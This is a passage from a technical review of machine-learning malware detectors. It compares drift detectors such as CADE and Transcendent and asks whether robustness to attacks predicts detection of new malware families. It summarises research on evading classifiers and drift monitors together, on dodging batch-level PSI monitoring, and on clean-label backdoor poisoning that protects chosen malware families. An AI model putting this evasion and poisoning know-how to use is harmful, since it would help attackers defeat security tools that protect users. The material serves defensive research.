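Transcendent can also use confidence, which is 1 minus the highest such share among the other classes. If the share is 0.32 for the predicted class and 0.08 for the other, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. A file with low credibility goes to an analyst.

The two tools can treat the same file very differently, as a small example shows. Suppose files lie along a line, with the decision boundary at 0. Ten harmless files are at 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and ten malicious files are at the negatives of those positions. The centre of the harmless class is 4. The median distance of harmless files from that centre is 1, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of those distances is also 1, with the MAD's scaling constant set to 1. Transcendent's credibility threshold is 0.1. An attacker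 alters a malicious file to move it to the harmless side.

| New position | CADE's lowest score | Flagged by CADE? | Credibility | Flagged by Transcendent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | 0.9 | No |
| 12 | 7 | Yes | 1 | No |

At position 1, the file is closer to the boundary than any harmless file, so Transcendent gives it a credibility of 0. At position 12, the file is far from every training file, so CADE flags it, but Transcendent gives it the highest possible credibility because all ten harmless files are closer to the boundary. Running both tools would catch the files at 1 and 12, but the one at 5 would still get through.

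Some new malware could get past this version of Transcendent without any attack. The toy detector described earlier gave malware hidden in a photo editor the lowest possible score, which is the most harmless, so the file's credibility would be 1.

### How well they work without an attack

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE by leaving each of eight Android malware families out of training in turn. On average, 96% of the apps CADE flagged belonged to the missing family, and it flagged 96% of that family's apps. They also tested it on Windows malware from a security company. When trained on ten families, it detected 153 of 160 unseen families. When trained on 15, it detected only 80% of the files from unseen families, and more of its false alarms were unusual members of known families.

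These tests, like Hassen and Chan's, used only malicious samples, so they don't show how well CADE would distinguish new malware from new harmless programs. A company screening downloads needs to make that distinction.

Barbero and colleagues did include harmless software. They trained a linear classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. Its F1 score averaged about 0.48 without Transcendent. On the apps that Transcendent didn't reject, the score averaged 0.83 with one version of Transcendent and 0.95 with another. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, fewer than the 80 that, by one estimate, an average company could label. In two of the three versions, every malicious app that Transcendent rejected had been classified as harmless.

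These scores may be too favourable. He et al. mention that a later version of the code corrected a data-snooping error, in which the method had used information it would not have in practice.

A drift detector is also limited to the features it receives. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that most detectors using the Drebin features work from a fixed list chosen at training time, and that CADE uses the same features as the classifier it monitors. Two apps that differ only in features outside the list are therefore identical to both the classifier and CADE. In the paper's Android data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A new family could contain much unfamiliar material that the drift detector never receives.

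### Fooling the classifier and the drift detector together

Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked malware classifiers and drift detectors together, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used one collection of Windows files and one of Android apps. The later files came from a one-month period that began about a month after the training data ended.

| | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Training files | 4,741 malicious, 17,565 harmless | 4,542 malicious, 40,947 harmless |
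| Files from the later month | 2,494 malicious, 3,718 harmless | 406 malicious, 3,697 harmless |
| Features an attacker could change | 17 of 2,381 | All 16,978, up to a limit |
| Files a person could inspect | 500 (8% of the month's files) | 500 (12%) |

The attacker knew 10% of the training files of each kind and used them to build substitute models. The attack then made the same feature changes to every malicious file. It could increase features but not decrease them, since removing something from a program is more likely to break it than adding something. Yang, Lie and Papernot altered feature lists without building the corresponding programs.

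Against the classifier alone, the smallest alteration succeeded on 78–79% of Windows malware and 71–72% of Android malware, depending on the substitute model. The largest succeeded on 96–100% of Windows malware and 95–99% of Android malware. These are percentages of all malicious files, including any that the classifier would have missed without the alteration.

To get past the whole system, an altered file also had to look less unusual than the 500 most unusual files of the later month, because a person would inspect those. Yang, Lie and Papernot plotted these combined success rates without giving exact values, but the plots still show which way the rates changed.

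With CADE in place, a larger alteration could make the attack less successful. Large changes produced combinations of features absent from the training data, and the autoencoder placed these files far from the harmless centre, like the file at position 12 in the example. On Android, changing 100 features instead of 50 made the attack slightly more successful against the classifier alone, but with two of the three substitute models it made the attack less successful against the classifier and CADE together. The attack could become more successful again when the attacker had more features to choose from, so the size of an alteration matters less than which features it changes.

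Transcendent was less likely to flag large alterations. Here it measured a file's distance from a decision boundary, so moving a file farther into the harmless side could make it seem more typical. The best substitute model for developing attacks on Transcendent was often an ordinary classifier, because alterations that make such a classifier label a file harmless with high confidence also tend to move the file away from the boundary. On Windows files, Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the classifier's own internal representation than when it used an autoencoder's. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the autoencoder's training, which is designed to keep malicious and harmless files far apart.

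A result from He and colleagues at first seems to contradict this. They ran an attack on 1,000 malicious Android apps that a classifier had detected, allowing 10 to 30 queries per app. Between 392 and 600 apps evaded the classifier, depending on the classifier and the number of queries. Transcendent then flagged most of the apps that had evaded the classifier, and one version of Transcendent flagged nearly all of them.

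The difference probably comes from the attacker's goal. He and colleagues' attack targeted only the classifier, so it could stop once a file crossed the boundary. That would leave the file near position 1 in the example, where Transcendent works best. Yang, Lie and Papernot's attack pushed files further. He and colleagues also used generous thresholds. The lowest was the bottom quartile of correctly classified files, so their rule could have sent up to a quarter of those files for inspection too.

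### Would this work for a new malware family?

In their main tests, Yang, Lie and Papernot altered malware from the training data, which is about as familiar as malware can be. They state that altering malware from the later month gave similar results, but they don't show those results. The later results would not settle the question for unfamiliar malware, because they did not separate new families from old ones.

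An alteration that moves known malware close to the centre of the harmless files could move a new family somewhere else, because the new family starts from a different place. This might help either the attacker or the defender. As an invented example, suppose a new family has 100 files and the classifier calls 60 of them harmless. Analysts inspect 30 of those 60 because they look unfamiliar, and the other 30 get through. The table shows two possible effects of an attack that makes the classifier call 90 of the files harmless.

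| | Called harmless | Caught on inspection | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Attack makes the files look stranger | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Attack makes the files look ordinary | 90 | 10 | 80 |

In the middle row, the attack succeeds against the classifier but lowers the share of new malware that gets past the whole system. Measuring only the classifier's misses would make the attack appear to raise that share.

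Analysts inspect the most unusual files first, so whether they reach an altered file also depends on how many files they can inspect and what else arrives that month. If many harmless programs have just changed, perhaps after an update to a popular programming tool, they may make up much of what analysts inspect. In the Android data, at least 94 of the 500 inspected files had to be harmless, because there were only 406 malicious files that month.

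Attacks on open-set recognition, which sorts malware into known families and sets aside the rest, seem to have received little attention. Yang, Guo and colleagues leave attacks on CADE to future work. A successful attack would make a new family look like a known one, but the tool would still call it malware. The main harm would be that analysts might take longer to realise they had a new family to study.

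### Hiding from a monitor that compares batches

Some defenders monitor a classifier's scores in bulk instead of examining individual files. If the scores shift, the incoming files have probably changed. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* tests whether an attacker can evade a classifier without causing such a shift. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, a neural network for Windows files, and alters feature lists directly. Some versions of the attack penalize changes that make the malware too different from the original.

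One measure of the shift is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the classifier's scores into bands and adds up

(c − r) · ln(c / r)

over the bands, where r is the share of unaltered malware in a band and c is the share of altered malware. A PSI of 0 means the two distributions match, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

| What the attack was penalised for | Largest change to any feature | Altered malware called harmless | Average PSI |
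|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 72% | 0.51 |
| Changing the relative sizes of a file's features | 0.1 | 53% | 0.38 |
| Moving each file far from its original | 0.1 | 3% | 0.08 |
| Making the whole batch look different | 0.1 | 58% | 0.30 |
| Making the whole batch look different | 0.2 | 95% | 0.33 |

The paper favours the penalty for moving each file far from its original, because it caused the least drift. But with that penalty, the attack was very weak, getting only 3% of malware past the classifier. The classifier may have missed some or all of that 3% even before the files were altered, since its overall accuracy was only somewhat above 95%.

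The penalty on the whole batch looks more useful to an attacker. When larger changes were allowed, the attack with this penalty got 95% of the malware through, compared with 72% without it, and shifted the scores less. The paper judges the penalty less favourably, based on a separate test with tiny changes, where it increased drift and the success rate stayed between 3% and 4%.

The monitor in these tests had an unrealistic advantage because it compared a batch of only altered malware with a batch of only unaltered malware. A successful attack changes malware's scores, so this comparison will usually reveal it. Defenders couldn't make the same comparison in practice, because they don't know in advance which files are malicious. In an ordinary stream of mostly harmless files, a few dozen files from a new family would barely move the overall distribution, whether or not anyone had altered them.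 Bulk monitoring may reveal that a classifier is becoming outdated, but it is weak protection against a small campaign. The paper didn't test the attacks against CADE or Transcendent, which check files one at a time.

### How poisoning exploits retraining

Retraining on a few well-chosen files can help a lot. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on one Android collection and tested it on a somewhat newer one, where its F1 score was only 0.70. When they labelled 150 newer apps that CADE had picked out as unfamiliar and added them to the training data, the score rose to 0.92. With 150 apps chosen by Transcend, Transcendent's predecessor, it rose to 0.76.

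If 150 files can improve a detector that much, a similar number of planted files might seriously weaken it. CADE's design assumes that nobody has planted or mislabelled any training files.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues showed in 2021 how an attacker could plant such files. Their attack is a clean-label backdoor: the planted files are harmless and correctly labelled, so checking the labels doesn't expose the attack. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) explains that the attack uses tools for interpreting a classifier's decisions to find influential features, then builds a trigger pattern from them. Malware from any family may then get past the retrained classifier if it carries the trigger.

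Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack published in 2023, is more selective. *PBP* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors, describes Jigsaw Puzzle's trigger as designed for one malware family and ineffective for others. This would suit an attacker who wants to protect only their own malware, and it should make the backdoor harder to find because the detector still catches other malware that carries the trigger.

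He and colleagues later reimplemented Jigsaw Puzzle and tried it on seven Android families, each time planting about 100 harmless apps in the training data, or 0.1% of the total. The table shows their results for triggers limited to features an attacker could add to a real app.

| Protected family | Apps in the family | Success within the family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| mobisec | 57 | 64% | 2% |
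| tencentprotect | 157 | 98% | 42% |
| anydown | 192 | 100% | 24% |
| leadbolt | 222 | 56% | 6% |
| eldorado | 335 | 92% | 37% |
| jiagu | 668 | 96% | 48% |
| kuguo | 2,897 | 83% | 33% |

The backdoor worked on most of the protected family in every case, but it was less selective than intended. When the protected family was jiagu, the trigger also worked on almost half of all other malware. The classifiers' F1 scores stayed at 0.91 or 0.92, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have raised suspicion.

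Restricting the attack to features an attacker could really add affects its success. When He and colleagues let the attack use any feature and then cut the unrealistic ones from the trigger, success fell to nearly zero for two malware families and to between 11% and 44% for the other five.

They also tested whether poisoning made the classifiers easier to fool with evasion attacks that didn't deliberately use the trigger. With realistic triggers, the evasion attack did better against the poisoned classifier than the clean one in four of seven cases, worse in two and the same in one. Each comparison used 100 malicious apps. Poisoning doesn't seem to weaken a detector much in general, so it mainly helps malware that carries the trigger.

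### When more poison makes the attack worse

Yang, Lie and Papernot also tested poisoning against a classifier and a drift detector together. The attacker added a trigger, the same feature changes used in the evasion tests, to harmless files. The defender then retrained both tools on data that included the most unusual of these files. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the researchers assumed that every file added at retraining came from the attacker. They then added the trigger to malware from the original training period.

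Against the classifier alone, poisoning could add almost nothing to the attack's success with the largest trigger on Windows. Attacks with 100 planted files succeeded 87–100% of the time, but the same feature changes had already fooled the unpoisoned classifier 96–100% of the time. Poisoning made more difference with the smallest trigger on Android, where success rose from about 72% without poisoning to about 87% with 4,000 planted files.

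Planting more files could make the attack less successful when a drift detector is present. To reconstruct the planted files accurately, the autoencoder has to keep them distinguishable from one another in the compressed space, but there is limited room near the harmless centre. As the number of planted files grows, the autoencoder starts placing files with the trigger further from that centre. Malware carrying the trigger is placed there too, which makes it look unusual.

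The effect was strongest for autoencoders with small compressed spaces. In one Windows test, raising the number of planted files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance between triggered malware and the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. In another, which differed only in the attacker's substitute model, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. Crowding plausibly explains the effect, but it evidently isn't the only factor, and a defender can't count on an attacker planting too many files.

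### Malware that appears after the poisoning

None of these experiments planted a backdoor and then introduced a malware family absent from training. He and colleagues split their data at random, so the protected families were probably in both the training and test data. We therefore have to infer how poisoning would affect the detection of a later family from how each attack works.

A general backdoor like that of Severi and colleagues could help new malware get past a detector. The planted files are harmless, so the attacker can install the backdoor without revealing the malware, or even before writing it. But the trigger might work better on some malware families than on others, like the fixed alterations discussed earlier.

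A selective backdoor depends more on timing. If the attacker has already written the new family but not released it, they can design the trigger around it, and the backdoor may protect the new malware from the day it is released. If they write the family later, the trigger may not suit it. The figures from He and colleagues for malware outside the protected family, 2% to 48%, give a rough idea of how well a trigger works on families it wasn't designed for, although most of those families were probably in the training data too.

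Other criminals' new malware families would benefit little from either kind of backdoor because they wouldn't contain the trigger. Poisoning could therefore make one attacker's new malware much more likely to get through while hardly changing the average miss rate for new families.

A backdoor may also outlast the update that introduced it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which concerns network traffic, points out that some detectors store old examples and retrain on them at every update, so one corrupted example can do harm repeatedly. A malware detector that keeps its old training files could have the same problem. But once analysts catch a few malicious files that carry the trigger and label them correctly, retraining on those files should weaken the trigger's association with harmless software. How long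 the backdoor helps a new malware family would then depend on how soon analysts catch the first few samples by other means.

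## Does resistance to attacks show that a detector will catch novel malware?

A detector's robustness, meaning how well it still catches known malware after limited alterations, seems largely separate from its ability to catch new families, so robustness may be poor evidence that it will catch them. Robustness is easier to test because researchers can make altered copies of known malware in almost any quantity, while samples from truly new families are scarce. Few studies measure both abilities on the same detectors. The most thorough, by Zaro, found that detectors could withstand nearly every alteration and still miss most attacks of a kind absent from their training data. That study covers network traffic, but results for malware files also suggest this separation.

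### Nearby variants and distant families

Suppose each file could be described by a single number. Harmless files lie between 0 and 4, and a known malware family lies at 10. An attacker can move a file by at most 1, so altered copies of the known malware lie between 9 and 11. A new family lies at 20. The table shows how three invented detectors would do.

| Files the detector flags | Known family (10) | Altered copies (9 to 11) | New family (20) |
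|---|---|---|---|
| Between 8 and 12 | Flagged | All flagged | Missed |
| 5 or higher | Flagged | All flagged | Flagged |
| 9.5 or higher | Flagged | Some missed | Flagged |

None of the three raises a false alarm. The first two are equally robust, but only one catches the new family. The third is less robust than the first but does better on new malware.

Altered copies test a detector only near malware it already knows, but a new family can lie anywhere. If the new family lay at 3, among the harmless files, all three detectors would miss it. Real files have thousands of features, so a new family can differ from the old ones in far more ways. Only experiments can show whether robustness predicts anything about new families, since that depends on where those families tend to lie and how a detector treats the space between them and known malware.

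### A test on network traffic

Zaro planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and held out some real attack families only to check that the two behaved alike. They didn't, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper.

Zaro used other researchers' corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded network traffic. Each record summarises one connection in 82 numbers, such as its duration and how many bytes each side sent. After Zaro removed duplicates and records with conflicting labels, about 1.7 million records remained. The attacks fall into six families, where "family" means a type of activity, such as guessing passwords, not a group of programs that share code.

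Zaro trained four detectors: two sets of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a convolutional network and a transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and ran the experiment five times, changing the training sample and the models' random starting values each time.

To measure robustness, Zaro altered known attacks using several methods, some with full access to the model and others with access only to its scores. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mostly those that depend on what the attacker's own computer sends, and could at most roughly double a typical feature's value. A detector's robustness score is its detection rate under the method that worked best against it. To measure detection of new attacks, Zaro retrained each detector without one attack family, tested it on that family, and averaged the results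 over all six families.

| Detector | Known families, unaltered | Known families, altered | Unseen families, unaltered | Unseen families, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% | Not tested |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% | Not tested |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% | Not tested |

Using the robustness score to estimate the detection rate for new attacks would overestimate it by 24 to 72 percentage points. The score was too high for every detector in every run.

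Zaro never altered attacks from the held-out families, so the study can't show whether doing so makes them more likely to get through, but its results do set an upper bound on the effect. Altering the attacks could raise the random forest's miss rate on unseen families by at most about 76 percentage points, and the transformer's by at most about 23, because the transformer already misses about 77% of these attacks.

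### Which families got through

The averages hide large differences between families.

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service from one source (DoS) | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Denial of service from many sources (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
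| Botnet traffic | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Web attacks | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% |

Both denial-of-service families flood a server with traffic, which probably explains why every detector caught DDoS after training on DoS. But the neural networks missed nearly all DoS traffic after training on DDoS. A detector trained on one family can evidently miss a similar one, even if training on the second would have let it catch the first.

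Detection also varied greatly between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The transformer's results on botnet traffic, mentioned earlier, varied even more. The botnet and web-attack results come from only 221 and 32 test records per run, respectively, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families. Leaving them out hardly changes the gaps, which then range from 24 to 66 points.

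### Was the attack too weak?

A detector can look robust because researchers attacked it badly. This is a particular concern for decision trees, because the usual attacks follow gradients, which trees don't have. Zaro therefore converted the problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of equations and limits whose possible solutions a solver can search exhaustively. For each record, the solver looked for any permitted change that would bring the score below the threshold.

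At the limit used for the robustness score, the solver proved that no such alteration existed for at least 99.8% of attack records with the random forest and nearly 100% with XGBoost. When the attacker could multiply a typical feature by about five, the figures were still at least 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. The neural networks had no comparable guarantee, and at this looser limit one attack cut the convolutional network's detection rate to 19%.

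Zaro hadn't expected the trees to do so well. They may rely heavily on the 40 features that the attacker couldn't change, such as the server's replies, though Zaro didn't check this. If they do, their robustness is a poor guide to how well they will detect new attacks, because a new family can differ from the old ones in all 82 features.

Many of the altered records also could not have occurred in real traffic. For example, the bytes per second might not match the total bytes divided by the duration. Zaro recalculated such features and repeated most of the attacks, and the gaps stayed about the same. Testing the detectors on traffic from after their training data also left large gaps, of 29 to 62 points for the three that Zaro retrained.

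### Would a detector built for unfamiliar attacks do better?

Zaro tried a simple form of open-set recognition on the tree models. The models learned a separate class for each known family instead of a single "attack" class, and they also flagged any record they classified as harmless with low confidence. This raised XGBoost's average detection of unseen families from 40% to 53% but lowered the random forest's from 76% to 67%. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from botnet traffic, one of the two families with few test records.

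Two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic did much worse, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of unseen attacks on average. Harmless traffic includes many odd connections, and with a false-positive limit of 1%, a detector flags an attack only if it looks stranger than 99% of that traffic. The two detectors still ranked a random attack above a random harmless record about 90% of the time, so they would have looked useful in a study that reported only that measure.

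Zaro repeated the main experiment on a second collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three of the detectors and three runs. Robustness was again high, between 96% and 100%, but average detection of unseen families was 83% for the random forest, 71% for XGBoost and 29% for the convolutional network. The gap between robustness and detection of unseen families was about 17 points for the random forest and 28 for XGBoost, both smaller than in the main experiment, and 68 for the convolutional network. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the data and the detector.

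### Does robustness at least rank detectors correctly?

Robustness could help in choosing between detectors, even if it overstates how well they detect new attacks, if the more robust ones also caught more new attacks. Zaro ranked the four detectors on both measures and found a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated.

The tree models ranked above the neural networks on both robustness and detection of unseen attacks, but the order within each pair reversed. XGBoost was more robust than the random forest by less than a tenth of a point, yet it caught about half as many unseen attacks. The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse on unseen attacks.

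Four detectors can be ranked in 24 ways, and five of those rankings would agree with the robustness ranking at least as well as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 5/24, or 0.21. Even a perfect match would have given 1/24, or 0.04. Zaro's study is good evidence that robustness overstates detection of new attacks in this setting, but with only four detectors it was unlikely to settle whether robustness ranks detectors correctly.

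The gap may not hold for malware files, and could even be reversed. Malware families often share code or packing tools, so a detector may recognise a new family more easily than a new type of network attack. File detectors can also be much less robust. For instance, the Android detector in *VOLTRON* caught most apps from unseen families, but one general method of hiding code got nearly all malware past it. Judging the detector by its robustness to that method would have greatly understated its performance on new families.

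### Rankings on Android malware

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors as part of ELSA, a European project on safe and secure AI. They describe decay over time and deliberate manipulation as separate problems and tested them in separate tracks. In the first track, an attacker who knew the features and observed the detector's scores could change up to 100 features. In the second, the attacker altered the apps themselves, without knowledge of the model. The third track measured performance on four sets of unaltered apps from 2020 to 2022. The training apps dated from 2017 to 2019.

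*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the detector that won the first track. It uses two neural networks, both trained on altered samples but to different degrees. If the first doesn't confidently classify an app as malicious, the second examines it. If the result is still inconclusive, the first classifies the app using a lower threshold. An attacker therefore has to fool two networks that represent the same app differently. The table shows the detector's results alongside those of the main competing designs.

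| Detector | Detection rate, unaltered | After 100 feature changes | After changes to the apps | Drift score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.782 |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.793 |

Drebin came last against both attacks and first on drift. SecSVM, the hardened version of Drebin, was more robust but did slightly worse on drift. The rank correlation between the third column and the last is 0, but it rises to 1 if Drebin is left out, because the other four detectors have the same order in both columns. Five detectors are too few to estimate the correlation. The best four drift scores also lie within 0.033 of one another, so their order may be partly chance.

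Still, Drebin shows that a detector can cope with newer malware without resisting attacks. DeepTrust did well at both, so the two abilities don't directly conflict. But the drift track, like other time-split tests, doesn't isolate new malware families.

The attacked malware was also newer than the training data, so these results add to the evidence that attacks work on malware that is new by date. Changes to the apps raised Drebin's miss rate from about 23% to 96%, but DeepTrust's hardly moved. (DeepTrust wasn't an official entry in that track.)

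McFadden and colleagues describe adaptation to drift and resistance to attacks as "largely orthogonal". They hardened Android detectors against their own attack. The detectors continued to resist it over three years of newer malware, but their accuracy on unaltered apps fell almost as much as ordinary detectors' did.

### Windows detectors that are good at both

The best evidence for a connection comes from EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues' comparison of 30 Windows detectors. A set of decision trees came first both on newer files and against attacks. Across all 30 detectors, the published scores for the two tests have a rank correlation of about 0.5. However, 29 of the 30 detectors are variations on five neural networks, so this is much weaker evidence than 30 independent designs would provide.

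There are also large exceptions. A network called NGramConv came second on newer files, with a score of 0.70 out of 1, but scored only 0.06 against attacks. Another network, BBDnn, came second against attacks. Ponte and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it misses much of the content an attacker adds. This limit may protect a detector against padding, but there is no obvious reason why it should help with a new malware family.

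Part of the correlation may exist because some detectors do poorly on every test. The original version of AvastStyleConv, another of the networks, scored only 0.78 on ordinary test files, 0.03 on newer ones and 0.01 against attacks.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* includes results on Windows malware families that were apparently not used in training. Its dataset has 670 families, split into 120 for training and 550 for testing. The table shows results for three of its detectors. The middle column is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

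| Detector | Malicious file scored higher | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network whose score can't fall when content is added | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest using 40 features that are hard to alter | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Decision trees using the much larger EMBER feature set | 97.5% | 75.0% |

The most robust of these three was by far the worst at telling malware from harmless software. A detector can be robust without being accurate. For example, one that gave every file the same high score would be perfectly robust but useless. But a detector can also do well on both measures, as the random forest did.

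The robustness figures come from attacks on 200 malicious samples that each detector had caught. The paper doesn't say whether they came from the training families or the test families. If they came from the test families, this was a small direct test of attacks on unseen malware, but without known families for comparison.

### A precedent from image recognition

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied a similar question with 204 image classifiers and 213 test conditions. A better classifier tends to do better on every test, so they first estimated how accurate each model should be on new photographs given its accuracy on the standard test. They then measured how far it exceeded that expectation:

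effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs, and β converts the first into the expected value of the second.

On a new set of photographs, effective robustness had almost no correlation with resistance to adversarial alterations (−0.05) and only a weak one with resistance to noise, blur and similar damage (0.24). The adjustment used to calculate effective robustness would also be useful for malware detectors, because it would reduce the influence of detectors that do badly on every test.

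However, models trained to resist adversarial alterations did better than expected on nearly identical frames from the same video, which are comparable to nearby variants of malware. Their overall accuracy on those frames was still usually no higher than that of ordinary models. Some also did better than expected on paintings and sculptures of familiar objects, which are not nearby variants of photographs, so training against alterations can sometimes help with less familiar inputs too.

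### Synthetic "zero-day" samples

Some researchers label altered or artificial samples "zero-day". Zaro's findings show why a high detection rate on these samples is weak evidence that a detector will catch new malware families. Zaro cites several papers that train or test detectors on such samples without checking whether the samples behave like new families.

Samples that lie farther from known attacks might be a better substitute. Zaro also tested blends of two attack families, calculated as

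λa + (1 − λ)b,

where a and b are records from different families and λ is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. The detectors caught 95% (random forest), 93% (XGBoost), 91% (convolutional network) and 71% (transformer) of the blends. These figures are again far higher than for real unseen families. Unlike the altered attacks, however, the blends ranked the four detectors in exactly the same order as the held-out families did. A random order would match one time in 24, so this may be a coincidence, but it would be worth testing with more detectors.

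Realistic artificial malware isn't necessarily novel. *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2026) describes classifiers trained only on artificial malware and tested on real malware. With the best generator, three types of classifier had F1 scores of 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00, compared with a baseline of 0.87. This test is a sensible way to check whether artificial samples resemble real malware, but a high score means they resemble malware researchers already have. Samples from a new family would probably score badly, because a classifier trained only on them would have learned little about the older families.

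Synthetic samples may still be useful for training. Mu, Shi and Dogan (2026), in *A Novel Solution for Zero-Day Attack Detection in IDS*, add artificial attacks to the training data of a network intrusion detector. To test the detector, they leave one type of attack out of the training data for both the generator and the detector, then measure how well the detector catches that type. They distinguish this from discovering true zero-day attacks. The design is sound because the detector's success doesn't depend on whether the artificial attacks are novel.

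Before using artificial samples as a test of novelty, researchers could check them in a similar way. They would build the samples without using a chosen family, then compare how well several detectors catch them with how well the same detectors catch the real family. They would need to repeat this with many families and compare the detection rates as well as their order, since Zaro's blends got the order right but the rates badly wrong. Where the data already has reasonable family labels, testing directly on held-out families is usually simpler, and in Zaro's case it took only a few extra training runs.

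## Do defences against attacks help with novel malware?

A defence against attacks could help with novel malware in two ways. It could lower the baseline miss rate, which is the share of new malware that gets through without being altered to fool the detector. Or it could limit how much the miss rate rises when attackers do alter new malware. The published defences are much better at the second than the first, and some of the strongest make the detector catch less unaltered malware.

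### Two separate benefits

If a detector catches a share D of novel malware and an attack works on a share A of what the detector catches, the total miss rate is 1 − D(1 − A), as derived earlier. A defence can raise D, lower A, or improve one while worsening the other. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | Detection rate on novel malware | Attack success rate | Misses, no attack | Misses, attack |
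|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Resists attacks | 40% | 10% | 60% | 64% |
| Resists attacks but catches less | 25% | 10% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Catches more but resists no better | 60% | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The last detector loses the most to the attack, 30 percentage points, but it still misses less malware than the undefended detector in both columns. The third loses only 2.5 points, but it does worse overall than the undefended one unless attackers alter more than about 86% of new malware.

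### How adversarial training works

McFadden and colleagues write adversarial training, or training on deliberately altered samples, as a min-max problem. With θ for the model's internal numbers, L for its error on a file, y for the correct label and Δ(x) for all the permitted alterations of a file with features x, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(h_θ(x′), y) ].

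The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for each file, the permitted alteration that maximises the detector's error. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing the model with the lowest average error when every file is altered this way.

Training the toy detector from the start of this report on disguised copies of malware, labelled malicious, would push its negative weights for help text and menus towards zero, so adding them would no longer disguise malware. But the score of the malware hidden in a photo editor would only rise from −3 to 0, below the threshold of 2, so the detector would still miss it.

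Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for real programs. Developers instead approximate it in rounds: attack the current detector, add the altered files that got through to the training data, retrain, and attack again. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* tests whether the repetition matters, using random forests and an attack tool that learns by trial and error which changes work. These are the shares of malware that got through:

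| Family | No defence | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 96% | 6% | 0% |
| Strab | 77% | 45% | 2% |
| DCRat | 96% | 90% | 0% |

For DCRat, one round barely helped, because the attacker found other alterations. Three to five rounds stopped almost every attack. The one Strab file that still got through took 3,118 queries, compared with an average of 31 before. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

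These results are encouraging, but they cover a very easy case. Each detector was trained on part of a set of 250 harmless files and 250 malicious files from one family, then tested on other members of that family altered by the same tool. The percentages imply only about 50 malicious test files per family, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 6%. No detector was tested on an unseen family or on malware from a later period.

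### Does it catch more new malware?

Training a detector on altered samples that fool it might also help it catch novel malware. Malware authors change their programs partly to avoid detection, so these samples might resemble future malware.

Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues tested this idea in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), with experiments that date mostly from 2022. They used two collections of Windows files. With EMBER2018, they trained detectors on three months of files and tested them on the next month. With a collection from the antivirus company Avast, which covered the second half of 2019 and had about 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless files a day, they trained on four weeks and tested on the fifth. They repeated this across each collection, so they always compared against a regularly retrained detector. This is a stricter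 comparison than in some earlier work, including studies of spam filters that had found adversarial training helpful against drift.

Their adversarial training altered feature lists, moving features in directions that increased the detector's error. As intended, the resulting detectors caught more of the artificially altered samples. On real malware from the following month or week, they did about as well as ordinary detectors, ranging from one point better to three points worse.

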